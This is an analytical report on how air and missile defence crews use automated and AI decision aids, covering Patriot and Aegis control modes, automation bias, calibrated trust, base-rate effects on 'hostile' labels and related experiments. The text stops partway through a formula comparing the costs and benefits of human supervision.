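# Organisation, training and procedures for using AI decision aids in air and missile defence

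## What decision aids do in air and missile defence

Air and missile defence aims to stop hostile aircraft, drones and missiles before they reach their targets. The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on the subject includes passive protection but mostly covers active defence, in which crews watch a radar picture, decide which objects are hostile and fire interceptors at them.

Air and missile defence crews have worked with software for decades. The objects they track move fast, several may arrive together, and friendly and civilian aircraft often share the same sky, so a computer does much of the sorting. A decision aid is software that classifies, ranks or recommends for a human who keeps some power to decide or to stop the action. Much of the public evidence on how crews use such aids comes from two American systems, the Army's truck-mounted Patriot missile system and the Navy's shipboard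 Aegis system. Both run on rules that engineers wrote. Military researchers now propose adding machine learning, in which the software derives its own criteria from examples.

The benefit of a decision aid depends on the crew as well as the program. An operator who lets a wrong output stand can kill friendly pilots, as happened with Patriot in Iraq in 2003, and one who ignores a correct output can let a missile through. Training, orders and procedures affect how often operators make these errors. They do so at particular points in an engagement, which are easiest to see by following one engagement from start to finish.

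### From detection to intercept

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a single manned vehicle, the engagement control station. According to *Patriot*, a profile of the system by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), two to four people work there at two consoles. The tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a crew may fire. The tactical control assistant sends the launch commands, and a communications operator listens to headquarters and the other batteries. Battalion headquarters coordinates several such stations. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Air Force controlling authority above the battalion holds the right to order an engagement. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years.

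First, software joins successive radar detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and course. The crew plays no part in this but has to work with any errors. Bad weather can produce a track where there is no aircraft, and Aegis has a function that removes such tracks from the display if they match preset criteria. Radio interference can also produce false tracks. Hawley reports that before one of the 2003 shootdowns, interference led a Patriot unit's equipment to display a ballistic missile that did not exist.

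The next step is classification, in which the software works out whether the track is a ballistic missile, a cruise missile, a drone or an aeroplane, largely from how the object moves. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a master's project at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) point out that fast missiles are easier to classify, while slower aircraft are easy to confuse with commercial traffic.

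Identification gives a tracked object a label such as friend, unknown or hostile. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), both Patriot and Aegis use the object's location and speed, its electronic emissions, and its response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A missing reply is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because its transponder may be broken or switched off. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted in the paper warns that the IFF equipment may be at fault and advises sending aircraft to look at the contact. If there is no time for that, the manual tells the crew to assume the contact is an enemy.

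People also have the most to add at this step. In Hawley's account of the Patriot decision cycle, the radar detects and classifies, and the humans apply outside information and context, such as a flight plan or a warning from headquarters that friendly jets are returning. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors share the job and can do it by hand even while the automatic functions are running.

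Once each track has a label, the software ranks the threats. A missile one minute from a defended airfield ranks above a drone that is still far away. The software then has to match targets with weapons. Patriot fires two families of interceptor. The older PAC-2 explodes near its target, while the PAC-3 destroys its target by hitting it directly, and one launcher can carry both. The best choice depends on the range, the type of target and how many rounds are left.

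The tactical control officer then compares the proposed shot with the rules of engagement and authorises or refuses it. After launch, the missile steers to the target using data from the radar or its own seeker, and the operator can still abort it in flight. A person or the system then has to assess the result and decide whether to shoot again.

Each step uses the output of the previous one. By the time the officer decides, the symbol on the screen already has a type, an identity and a rank. Checking that the rules permit firing at a hostile missile does not confirm that the track is one.

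### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic control

Hawley defines manual control as human operators doing most or all of the task. In semi-automatic mode, which he calls in-the-loop control, the system recommends an engagement and fires only if a human authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires at tracks that meet set criteria unless a human stops it. The human's job is then supervisory control, which means setting goals, watching the automation and stepping in when needed.

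The table below follows Kahn and colleagues' comparison of the two systems' functions. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a stored set of rules that the crew can switch on, unlike the written doctrine that tells a force how to fight.

| What the software does | What the crew does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the track and its data | Assigns the identity | Manual identification | Manual identification |
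| Assigns the identity | Monitors and corrects | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine; separate doctrines send IFF queries within a set area and drop false tracks |
| Picks out threatening targets | Decides and fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode, which also ranks the targets | Auto SM doctrine |
| Fires at tracks that meet set criteria | Can halt the engagement | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

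Identification and engagement have separate settings, so a crew can run automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. The person who authorises the shot is then approving a target that the machine identified. It is true that a human makes the final decision in this arrangement, but that description gives little information about how much the human has judged.

The sources differ on how much human involvement Patriot needs. CSIS writes that only the final launch decision requires a human, which fits semi-automatic mode. Hawley describes an automatic mode in which even the launch needs no human action, as do Kahn and colleagues.

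Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that operators have few ways to influence the engagement logic while it runs, short of stopping it. He traces this to Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept incoming nuclear warheads at the edge of space. An engineer at Patriot's prime contractor told him that the company had adapted the logic from that system. Almost anything Safeguard detected would have been a target, and the tolerance for error in a nuclear war was high. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered air, where the same logic proved "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

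Hawley accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for a human to take part in directly, and that they need more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. The same crew may therefore need one mode for a missile and another for an aeroplane, possibly within minutes, and has to remember which is on.

### Rule-based and learned aids

A rule-based aid applies criteria written by people. For example, it might label an object a ballistic missile if the object exceeds a certain speed and descends more steeply than a certain angle. When a label is wrong, an engineer can find the rule responsible and see which threshold the track crossed. Crews can also learn the rules, at least in outline, which gives them some idea of where the aid will fail.

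To build a learned aid, engineers collect many correctly labelled tracks, either recorded or simulated. A training procedure then adjusts a model's numerical weights, often a great many of them, until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes the criterion the model applies. It exists only as the combined effect of the weights, so the reasons for a particular output are harder to inspect, although an engineer can test which inputs change it.

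Errors become harder to predict for the same reason. A learned classifier tends to do well on tracks that resemble its training data, but this resemblance may not match what a person would call similar. It may correctly label a new type of drone, or an old type flying an unfamiliar route, or it may assign the wrong label with high confidence. In war, the opponent has strong reason to present unfamiliar cases.

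A model with fixed weights is as stable as a set of rules, but when engineers retrain it on new data, it may correct an old error and introduce a new one on tracks it used to handle well. Some of what a crew learned from months of working with the earlier version will then be wrong, even though the display may look the same.

These are differences of degree. Patriot's engineers could inspect its rules, and the system still produced a phantom missile that its operators did not recognise as one. Knowledge of the mechanism helps less with a learned aid. Findings about operators, such as their tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right, probably carry over from rule-based systems because they concern people. Teaching crews a list of known weak spots carries over less well, because the list for a learned aid will be incomplete and may go out of date at the next retraining.

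### The Naval Postgraduate School study of 2020

Jones and colleagues tried to work out how much of the engagement sequence an AI aid should take over. They took the US military's targeting sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), often called the kill chain, and divided it into 17 decisions. For each decision, they rated how likely an error would be if software made it, and how bad the consequences would be. They used the combined score to set a level of automation on a ten-point scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which runs from fully human (level 1) to fully automated (level 10).

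Seven decisions, including collecting data, updating the track and issuing orders, scored as low-risk and went to level 10. Five, including classifying the target, went to level 7, where the software acts and then informs the operator. Ranking the target, attacking it and authorising a second attack went to level 5, where the operator approves the software's proposal. The two high-risk decisions, checking whether friendly forces are too close and selecting the method of attack, stayed at level 3, where the software offers options and a human chooses.

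The rating for classification looks optimistic. The team rated the consequence of misclassification as severe but its likelihood as the lowest possible. Hawley, writing about Patriot, a system in actual use, considers classification and identification mistakes a substantial danger in the airspace where Patriot operates.

The team then simulated the sequence under time limits. They used published ranges and speeds to work out the time between detection and impact for three Chinese weapons, and ran each scenario 1,000 times, randomly varying the duration of every step by up to 10 per cent.

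| Scenario | Threat and sensor | Minutes available | Automation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stress | WZ-8 drone, early-warning radar | 58.65 | Level 1 throughout | 100% |
| Moderate stress | DF-21D missile, early-warning radar | 9.72 | Levels set by risk | 0% |
| Moderate stress, revised | The same | 9.72 | Six decisions raised | 100% |
| High stress | DF-17 hypersonic missile, Aegis radar | 1.51 | Level 10 throughout | 83.5% |

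The middle rows show that the missile always arrived first when automation stayed at the levels the team judged safe. To beat the missile, the team had to increase the automation of six decisions, including both of those it had rated high-risk. Jones and colleagues conclude that a defender will probably have to accept more risk to respond in time.

The conclusion may be right, but the simulation supports it less than the percentages suggest. The team calculated decision times from the lengths of the scenarios instead of timing a crew or a program. It divided the slowest scenario's 58.65 minutes by 17 and used the result, about three and a half minutes, as the time a human needs for one decision. It divided the fastest scenario's 1.51 minutes by 17 to get the machine's time, about five seconds. Humans succeed against the drone because the model assumes they need exactly as much time as the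 drone allows.

The figure of 9.72 minutes also does not match the study's own table, which lists the DF-21D with a range of 12,000 kilometres. At the speed given there, a radar that can detect the missile at 4,828 kilometres would have it in view for about 23 minutes. The 9.72 minutes fits a range of 2,000 kilometres, which is probably what the team intended. The difference changes the result, because by the study's step times the risk-based settings need at most about 22 minutes. With the table's figures, they would have finished before the missile arrived.

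More important for the use of decision aids, the simulated software never makes a mistake. Detection and destruction always succeed, there is one threat at a time, and no track gets the wrong identity. Speed is the only thing that can vary, so more automation can only help. The team also left out crewed aircraft, the targets a defender is most likely to confuse with its own side, assuming that friendly fighters would deal with them. The simulation still supports a narrower conclusion about hypersonic missiles. If a threat leaves a minute and a half, a crew cannot deliberate over 17 decisions in a row, so any human judgement about that class of target has to come earlier, in the choice of mode and criteria.

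The aid exists only as a design. It would connect to the sensors and weapons only through a shared network, and its internal stages would run in series, so an early failure would stop every later stage. Most of the techniques the team chose come from expert systems, which are programs that encode specialists' knowledge as rules. The aid would use decision theory to weigh the evidence for a classification, stored knowledge of each weapon's capabilities to compare options, and simple triggers to send the firing command. Jones and colleagues thought machine learning might refine such algorithms from field data, but they expected an aid that stores its experience and learns from it to be at least ten years away. They also worried that a central AI system would overload the network and lose some of the time it was supposed to save.

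### In service, on trial and proposed

The most recent change to Patriot's control station that CSIS describes came in 2019, when the Army deployed an upgraded station compatible with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). This network lets a battery complete an engagement using targeting data from other sensors. The Army used it to shoot down two cruise-missile targets in December 2019 and two more in August 2020, during a user trial that lasted several months. CSIS relies on the Pentagon's test office for its account of the data link. Its claim that the consoles and software improved deserves some caution, because it cites trade literature, including an article reprinted by Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor.

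Such a network changes the crew's task even if it uses no machine learning. The officer who approves a shot may be looking at a track from another unit's radar, and may know little about how that radar tends to go wrong.

In a 2025 doctrine note, the US Air Force states that safety-critical systems should use AI within human-AI teams. The note is official guidance on how to employ AI, but it doesn't show that any particular aid has reached a crew. Couch and Miller (2025) quote it in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, a talk from the Air Force Institute of Technology, and propose an aid that would follow the guidance and help a pilot identify another aircraft. Neither this proposal nor the one by Jones and colleagues is a fielded system. The combat experience analysed by Hawley and by Kahn and colleagues comes from rule-based automation, so applying it to learned aids is extrapolation.

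Couch and Miller start from the premise that an AI aid cannot speed up a single decision while a human is in the loop, because the decision takes as long as the person needs to work through the evidence. They therefore propose dividing the work by level. The software would run the sensors, combine their reports and recommend an identity while the pilot only supervised. The pilot would then make the final identification.

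The display would show more than a label, to give the pilot something to judge. For each hypothesis, such as "this aircraft is an enemy", the software would use a method called subjective logic to compute belief (*b*), disbelief (*d*) and ignorance (*u*), where *b* + *d* + *u* = 1. A plain probability of one half can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Ignorance is low in the first case and high in the second. The display would also break the result down by sensor. In one example from the slides, the overall belief is "enemy" while part of the sensor evidence points to "neutral", and the pilot can decide which sensor to rely on in the circumstances or get more information. The slides present no trial with pilots, so it is not yet known whether a pilot would have time to use the display in flight.

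## Appropriate use and calibrated trust

Couch and Miller designed their display to help a pilot judge how far to believe a machine's output. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have written about that judgement for decades. They distinguish several concepts that people tend to confuse when they talk about trusting a system.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

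*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, treats trust as an attitude. An operator trusts an aid to the extent that they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the aid's output or leaving the aid running. Trustworthiness is how well the aid can do the job in current conditions.

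People can trust an automated system more or less than it deserves. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* (Thompson, 2021), a master's thesis by a US Marine Corps captain, argues that feelings and social norms can change a user's trust in an AI even when its performance stays the same. Thompson is interested in how this could be used for deception. An enemy who cannot damage an aid might still persuade its users to stop trusting it.

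Operators' reliance on automation can also differ from their trust in it. Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow. Trust comes early in this sequence and reliance at the end, so time pressure or workload can change reliance without changing trust. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. Conversely, an air defence operator with thirty tracks on the screen and no time to check any of them might rely on the labels without trusting them.

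Reliance is appropriate when the operator accepts the aid's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. In another of Lee and See's cases, the pilots of an Airbus A320 relied on their autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Operators can apply this definition only in hindsight, because if they already knew whether the output was right, they would not need the aid. In practice they have to work with a probability, and a sensible decision will sometimes turn out badly.

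Calibrated trust matches what the aid can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. With good resolution, a large change in the aid's capability produces a large change in trust. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode according to its own merits. If an aid correctly classifies 98 per cent of ballistic missiles but only 80 per cent of slow aircraft, a crew that trusts it at about 90 per cent for everything may be right on average, but it will trust the aid too little on ballistic missiles and too much on slow aircraft. With high temporal specificity, a crew adjusts its trust as the aid's capability changes over time, trusting it less when radio interference starts and more when it stops.

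People can base their trust in an aid on its record, how it works, or its intended purpose. Lee and See report that trust based on only one of these can be volatile. They wrote about automation in general, mostly rule-based, but the point probably matters more for aids built with machine learning, because crews have little besides the record to go on.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The standard names for inappropriate reliance come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the automation or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. They write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often produce them by ignoring how rare the condition to be detected is when they set the balance between false alarms and misses. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due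 regard for how it will affect the people involved. The operator is then left with whatever work the machine doesn't do, which can encourage both misuse and disuse.

Both errors occur across different kinds of operator. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, notes that people often under-use aids and often rely on them too much. In a military example of disuse, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

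Automation bias is a form of misuse in which a person follows an automated output, or waits for one, despite evidence to the contrary. It produces errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when an air defender overlooks an approaching missile because the aid labelled it friendly. It also produces errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a wrong output, such as by firing at a friendly aircraft because the aid labelled it hostile.

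*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a simulator experiment that tested 25 pilots for errors of omission and commission. To test for omission, the experimenters had the automation load wrong data, such as a wrong altitude clearance, without warning. The pilots missed 55 per cent of these failures. To test for commission, they set off an automated engine-fire warning while every other engine reading stayed normal. All 25 pilots shut the engine down. The more experienced pilots were less likely to notice the automation's failures, which suggests that experience with a reliable machine can lead people to stop checking it.

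A more accurate aid can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator whose checks almost never find an error has good reason to check less often, and is then more likely to miss an error when it occurs.

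A visible mistake can turn overtrust into undertrust. Konaev and colleagues report that users tend to start with high expectations of an intelligent system, and that after an error they often rate it as less reliable than it is. Trust seems to drop most when the error comes early. A crew could therefore overtrust a new aid in its first week and underuse it in the second, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

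The evidence Lee and See review gives little support for excluding people from the console because they are trusting. In one 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but they present this as a possibility to investigate.

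Nearly all of these findings concern rule-based automation. Konaev and colleagues think that users may trust learned systems too much because the systems are sophisticated, or hesitate to use them because they do not understand them.

### When a crew should fire

Decision theory gives a simple benchmark for what a crew should do with an uncertain track. Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, given everything the crew knows. Let C_F be the cost of hitting a friend and C_M the cost of letting an attacker through. If the crew fires, it makes a mistake only when the track is friendly, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × C_M. Firing is the better choice when

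(1 − *p*) × C_F < *p* × C_M

which rearranges to

*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If letting an attacker through and hitting a friend are equally bad, the crew should fire at any track that is more likely to be hostile than not. If letting the attacker through is ten times worse, as it might be for a missile with a chemical warhead heading for a crowded base, the probability of hostility needed to justify firing falls to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If hitting the friend is ten times worse, it rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. One crew could therefore be right to fire and another right to hold fire on the same kind of track with the same label.

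The chance that an interceptor will miss does not change the probability threshold for firing, provided misses are equally likely against friends and enemies, because a lower chance of a hit reduces the harm and the benefit of firing in the same proportion. When interceptors are scarce, the crew should require a higher probability that the target is hostile before firing, because each shot leaves fewer interceptors for later threats.

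The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. While an aircraft is still far away, a crew can often spend a few seconds querying it again or calling headquarters, and the answer may change *p* considerably. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the expected value of the new information exceeds the added risk from the delay. The crew has to choose between firing and holding fire only when the time for a successful intercept is about to run out.

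The engine-fire result is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If the simulated aircraft could fly safely without that engine, shutting it down needlessly would have done little harm, while ignoring a real fire could have destroyed the aircraft. The normal readings made a fire less likely, but a careful pilot might still have shut the engine down. Following an output that turns out to be wrong is evidence of bias only if the person should have known at the time that the probability was below the threshold.

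### What a "hostile" label is worth

Applying the rule requires a probability, but the aid usually gives the operator a label. To convert the label into a probability, the operator needs the base rate, which is the proportion of hostile objects among everything the aid has to label. The aid's accuracy figures do not include the base rate.

Suppose a hypothetical aid labels 99 per cent of hostile missiles "hostile" and mislabels 0.1 per cent of friendly aircraft the same way. If it assesses 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly aircraft, it produces on average 990 correct "hostile" labels and one false one, so the label is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If there are instead 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile, the 990 correct labels come with 4,000 false ones, and the label is right only about 20 per cent of the time.

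| Friendly aircraft per hostile missile | Chance that a "hostile" label is right | Firing is the better choice if C_F / C_M is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 990 |
| 100 | 90.8% | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 49.7% | 0.99 |
| 4,000 | 19.8% | 0.25 |

The aid is equally accurate in every row. In the first row, a crew with no other information should fire unless hitting a friend is about a thousand times worse than letting the missile through. In the last row, four out of five tracks labelled hostile are friendly, so the crew should fire only if letting the missile through is more than four times worse than hitting a friend. That may be true of some missiles, so a low base rate alone doesn't determine whether to fire.

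Better software would help, but to make the label 99 per cent reliable at 4,000 to one, engineers would have to cut the mislabelling rate from one friendly aircraft in 1,000 to one in 400,000.

The last row is close to the situation in Iraq in 2003. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Defense Science Board task force counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat. The task force called this a "4,000-to-1" ratio of friendly to enemy, although its counts give about 4,600 to 1. If the illustrative aid had labelled each sortie once, it would have called 41 friendly flights hostile, alongside roughly nine real missiles, assuming one per attack.

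These figures give only a rough idea of what an individual crew faced. They cover a whole theatre for a month, an aircraft could pass several batteries on one sortie, and one attack could involve more than one missile. The ratio would also have changed by the hour. A warning that the enemy had just launched a missile towards a battery, for example, would have made a "hostile" label much more credible for a few minutes. Still, the count shows that conditions were far from what the army expected. Brookings reports that Patriot units deployed expecting heavy missile attacks, the conditions in which a "hostile" label is most believable. Instead, the sky was full of allied aircraft, and the units shot down two of them after the system misclassified them as missiles.

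A second piece of evidence can raise the probability considerably if it is independent of the first. Suppose, again for illustration, that hostile missiles never answer an IFF query and that 5 per cent of friendly aircraft also fail to answer. A missing reply is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. At 4,000 to one, a missing reply would raise the probability that a track labelled "hostile" is a missile from 20 to about 83 per cent. However, Patriot and Aegis already use the IFF response when they assign an identity. If a friendly aircraft was mislabelled because its transponder was broken, an operator who treats the missing reply as confirmation counts the same fault twice.

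A learned classifier often gives a confidence score, which reflects the mix of examples in its training data. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, and that on this mix 99 per cent of the tracks it scores at 99 per cent are hostile. Those are odds of 99 to one. If there are 4,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one in operation, the odds become 99 to 4,000, and the probability that a track with that score is hostile falls to about 2.4 per cent. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the new ratio. Without the correction, the display will still show 99 per cent. The calculation also assumes that hostile and friendly tracks each look as they did in training.

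Calibrated trust therefore depends on the situation as well as the machine. In exercises full of enemy missiles, an operator may correctly learn that a "hostile" label is nearly always right. That belief would be badly wrong over Iraq in April 2003, even with the same software.

### Experiments on advice and trust

Researchers have run few controlled experiments on how military personnel respond to automated advice. The largest body of data comes from civilians. In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries (the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia). Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin of the United States Military Academy at West Point then repeated the task with military cadets, and they describe both rounds in their 2026 paper.

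Each participant decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten scored rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features obscured. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. In a control condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

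In the nine-country sample, people were more likely to change their answers when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested. Kahn and colleagues also report that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident and those who know more judge better. If this pattern holds for decision aids in general, a short introduction to AI might make a crew more prone to automation bias than no introduction.

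For the military round, the director of a compulsory international relations course at West Point invited 529 cadets in May 2025 to take the survey for a small amount of course credit, and 236 completed it. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public (702 people) | Cadets (236 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
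| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Changed answer, adviser described as well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser described as still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI less than half as often. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice score, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background knowledge of it. None of those other factors had a significant effect, so it is hard to attribute the difference to what the cadets knew about AI. Kahn and colleagues think military training is the likely reason but say they cannot prove it. Another possible reason is that the public were guessing, since the task offered two answers and their practice score (first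 row) was about what chance would produce. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The adjustment for practice score may not have removed this effect, because five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

Although the cadets' reliance on AI differed greatly from the public's, their general trust in it was almost the same, averaging 0.61 on an index from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the public. The cadets were more likely than the public both to find AI exciting and to call it dangerous, and on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than people.

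Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' greater response to well-tested advisers as a sign of good calibration. Responding this way is a reasonable habit, because testing is ordinarily evidence of quality. In this experiment, however, the description of testing was unrelated to accuracy, since the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct under both descriptions. The cadets were responding to a claim about trustworthiness, and an exaggerated claim would presumably have influenced them too.

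The study's finding on the opposite error, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, is weaker. They report that participants rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier AI rounds, with hardly any difference between the groups, and conclude that aversion is much more common than bias. But only about half of those rounds carried correct advice, so the figure would mean that nearly nine in ten people who received correct advice rejected it. That is implausible for cadets who got 77 per cent of their practice answers right and would often have agreed with the advice already. The count seems to include everyone who kept their original answer, even those who already agreed with the advice, so it can't show whether the cadets were too sceptical. The study also could not detect errors of omission, because participants never had to notice a problem unprompted.

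Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, came closer to a military cockpit by putting 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience into an F-16 simulator. Each participant directed four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet in missions to find and destroy enemy air defences. Each mission contained five tracks, some real targets and some decoys, and the tablet showed a confidence score that combined the sensors' readings. Participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack, but they could also check the individual sensor readings. After each decision, participants received a report showing whether they had been right.

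Each participant flew four missions. In one the scores were accurate throughout, in another they were inaccurate throughout, and in the other two they changed partway. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. The average was 3.82 in missions where the scores were accurate or started accurate, and 2.37 where they were inaccurate or started inaccurate. Participants also followed the recommendations more often and identified more tracks correctly in the missions with accurate scores.

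So trust did respond to accuracy, but it seems to have responded mostly to the first few recommendations. When accuracy changed partway through a mission, trust did not change significantly. It then started afresh in the next mission. This is a failure of temporal specificity, and it matters for a crew whose aid works well in the morning and meets jamming in the afternoon. The evidence for it is fairly thin, however. The missions were short, with only two or three tracks after the change, and the paper's table of conditions disagrees with its text about which of two missions had which pattern of accuracy. (The version in the text fits the ratings better.)

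Trust ratings given in flight did not correlate significantly with accuracy or with following the recommendations. Scores on a questionnaire after each mission correlated more strongly, at 0.41 with accuracy and 0.48 with following the recommendations. Commanders would therefore learn more about whether operators rely on an aid appropriately by watching how they respond to wrong recommendations than by asking how much they trust it. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE USA, a simulation and training company that paid for the study, and one of the study's aims was to validate a trust measure from their earlier research.

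It is uncertain how much of this applies to air defence crews. The cadets will become army officers and the pilots had served in combat aircraft, but neither experiment tested people who operate Patriot or Aegis. Participants worked without a crew or headquarters, and no real aircraft was at risk. The adviser in the identification task was a description on a screen and the simulator's scores were scripted, so neither study tested a working machine-learning system. The weight participants gave to first impressions and to assurances about testing seems the finding most likely to apply to air defence crews.

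The accuracy of the advice is a bigger obstacle. In the identification task the advice was wrong about half the time, and participants in the simulator learned the truth after every decision. A fielded aid would be right far more often, and feedback in war may arrive late or never. If Lyell and Coiera are right that consistently accurate aids produce more automation bias, the West Point figure of 8.3 per cent may understate how often an experienced crew would follow a wrong label. No participant in these experiments spent weeks monitoring friendly traffic for a possible missile with an aid that had always been right.

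## Why supports outside the software are needed

Much of an air defence crew's work is watching friendly traffic for weeks with an aid that is nearly always right. An army can make that work easier without changing the software. It can choose which mode crews use by default, how long operators train, whom they must call before firing, and whether returning aircraft fly past missile batteries. These are support structures, meaning organisational, training or procedural arrangements outside the aid that help people use it appropriately.

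### Two classifications

In *Strategy to Improve the Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Singapore Army major Peh sorts the influences on an operator's trust in an AI-enabled air and missile defence aid into five groups: the operational environment, the organisational environment, the operator, the aid, and the dynamics between operator and aid. The organisation affects trust because an operator's competence, military culture and mental picture of the system come largely from it. Peh also lists threats to the defence, which include missiles and fighters as well as three that concern the crew and its aid: a recommendation that conflicts with the crew's own tactics, too little trust in the aid, and too much trust in it.

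Peh uses DOTMLPF-P, the US military checklist for closing a capability gap, to look for remedies. It stands for doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and policy. A better algorithm or display comes under materiel, which means equipment. The other seven headings cover remedies outside the equipment. An army might, for example, change the default mode (doctrine) or keep operators in the job for longer (personnel).

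Kahn and colleagues sort the sources of automation bias into three levels. At the user level, bias depends on what people know about a technology and how confident they are in it and in themselves. At the design level, it depends on the interface and the feedback it gives, and at the organisational level, on training, procedures and policy. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), research on trust has used a similar division into human, technological and environmental factors.

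Kahn and colleagues' levels help identify where an error came from, and Peh's checklist helps identify who could fix it, which is often someone at a different level. For example, Kahn and colleagues treat drivers' misunderstanding of their car's automation as a user-level problem, but they recommend qualification standards, which an individual driver cannot create.

### The argument

The case for supports outside the software has four premises: a decision aid will sometimes be wrong in ways its designers did not foresee; someone has to catch those errors in the time available; people who only monitor automation do this badly without help; and doctrine, training and procedure can improve their chances. If all four are true, an army that puts a human in charge of the aid and does nothing more has a safeguard that will often fail when the aid is wrong.

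### Errors that designers do not foresee

Engineers can test an aid only in situations they have thought of or have data on. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a Naval Postgraduate School project, that the data for a machine-learning aid must represent the operation it will serve in, and that collecting and checking such data is a major task. An enemy might also plant false examples in the data. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted by Brookings, argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the sample used to build and verify a system.

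Johnson and colleagues also call AI systems non-deterministic and adaptive, which is true of some designs but not usually of a classifier with fixed weights. The project drew on a literature review and a risk analysis of imagined scenarios, so it gives reasons to expect unforeseen errors but doesn't measure how common they are.

Better AI might eventually make human supervision unnecessary, or even harmful. A simple model gives the conditions. Let *e* be the proportion of the aid's proposed shots that are aimed at friends. Let *c* be the proportion of those wrong shots that a supervisor stops, and *f* the proportion of right shots that the supervisor stops by mistake. If hitting a friend and letting an attacker through are equally bad, supervision does more good than harm when

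*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

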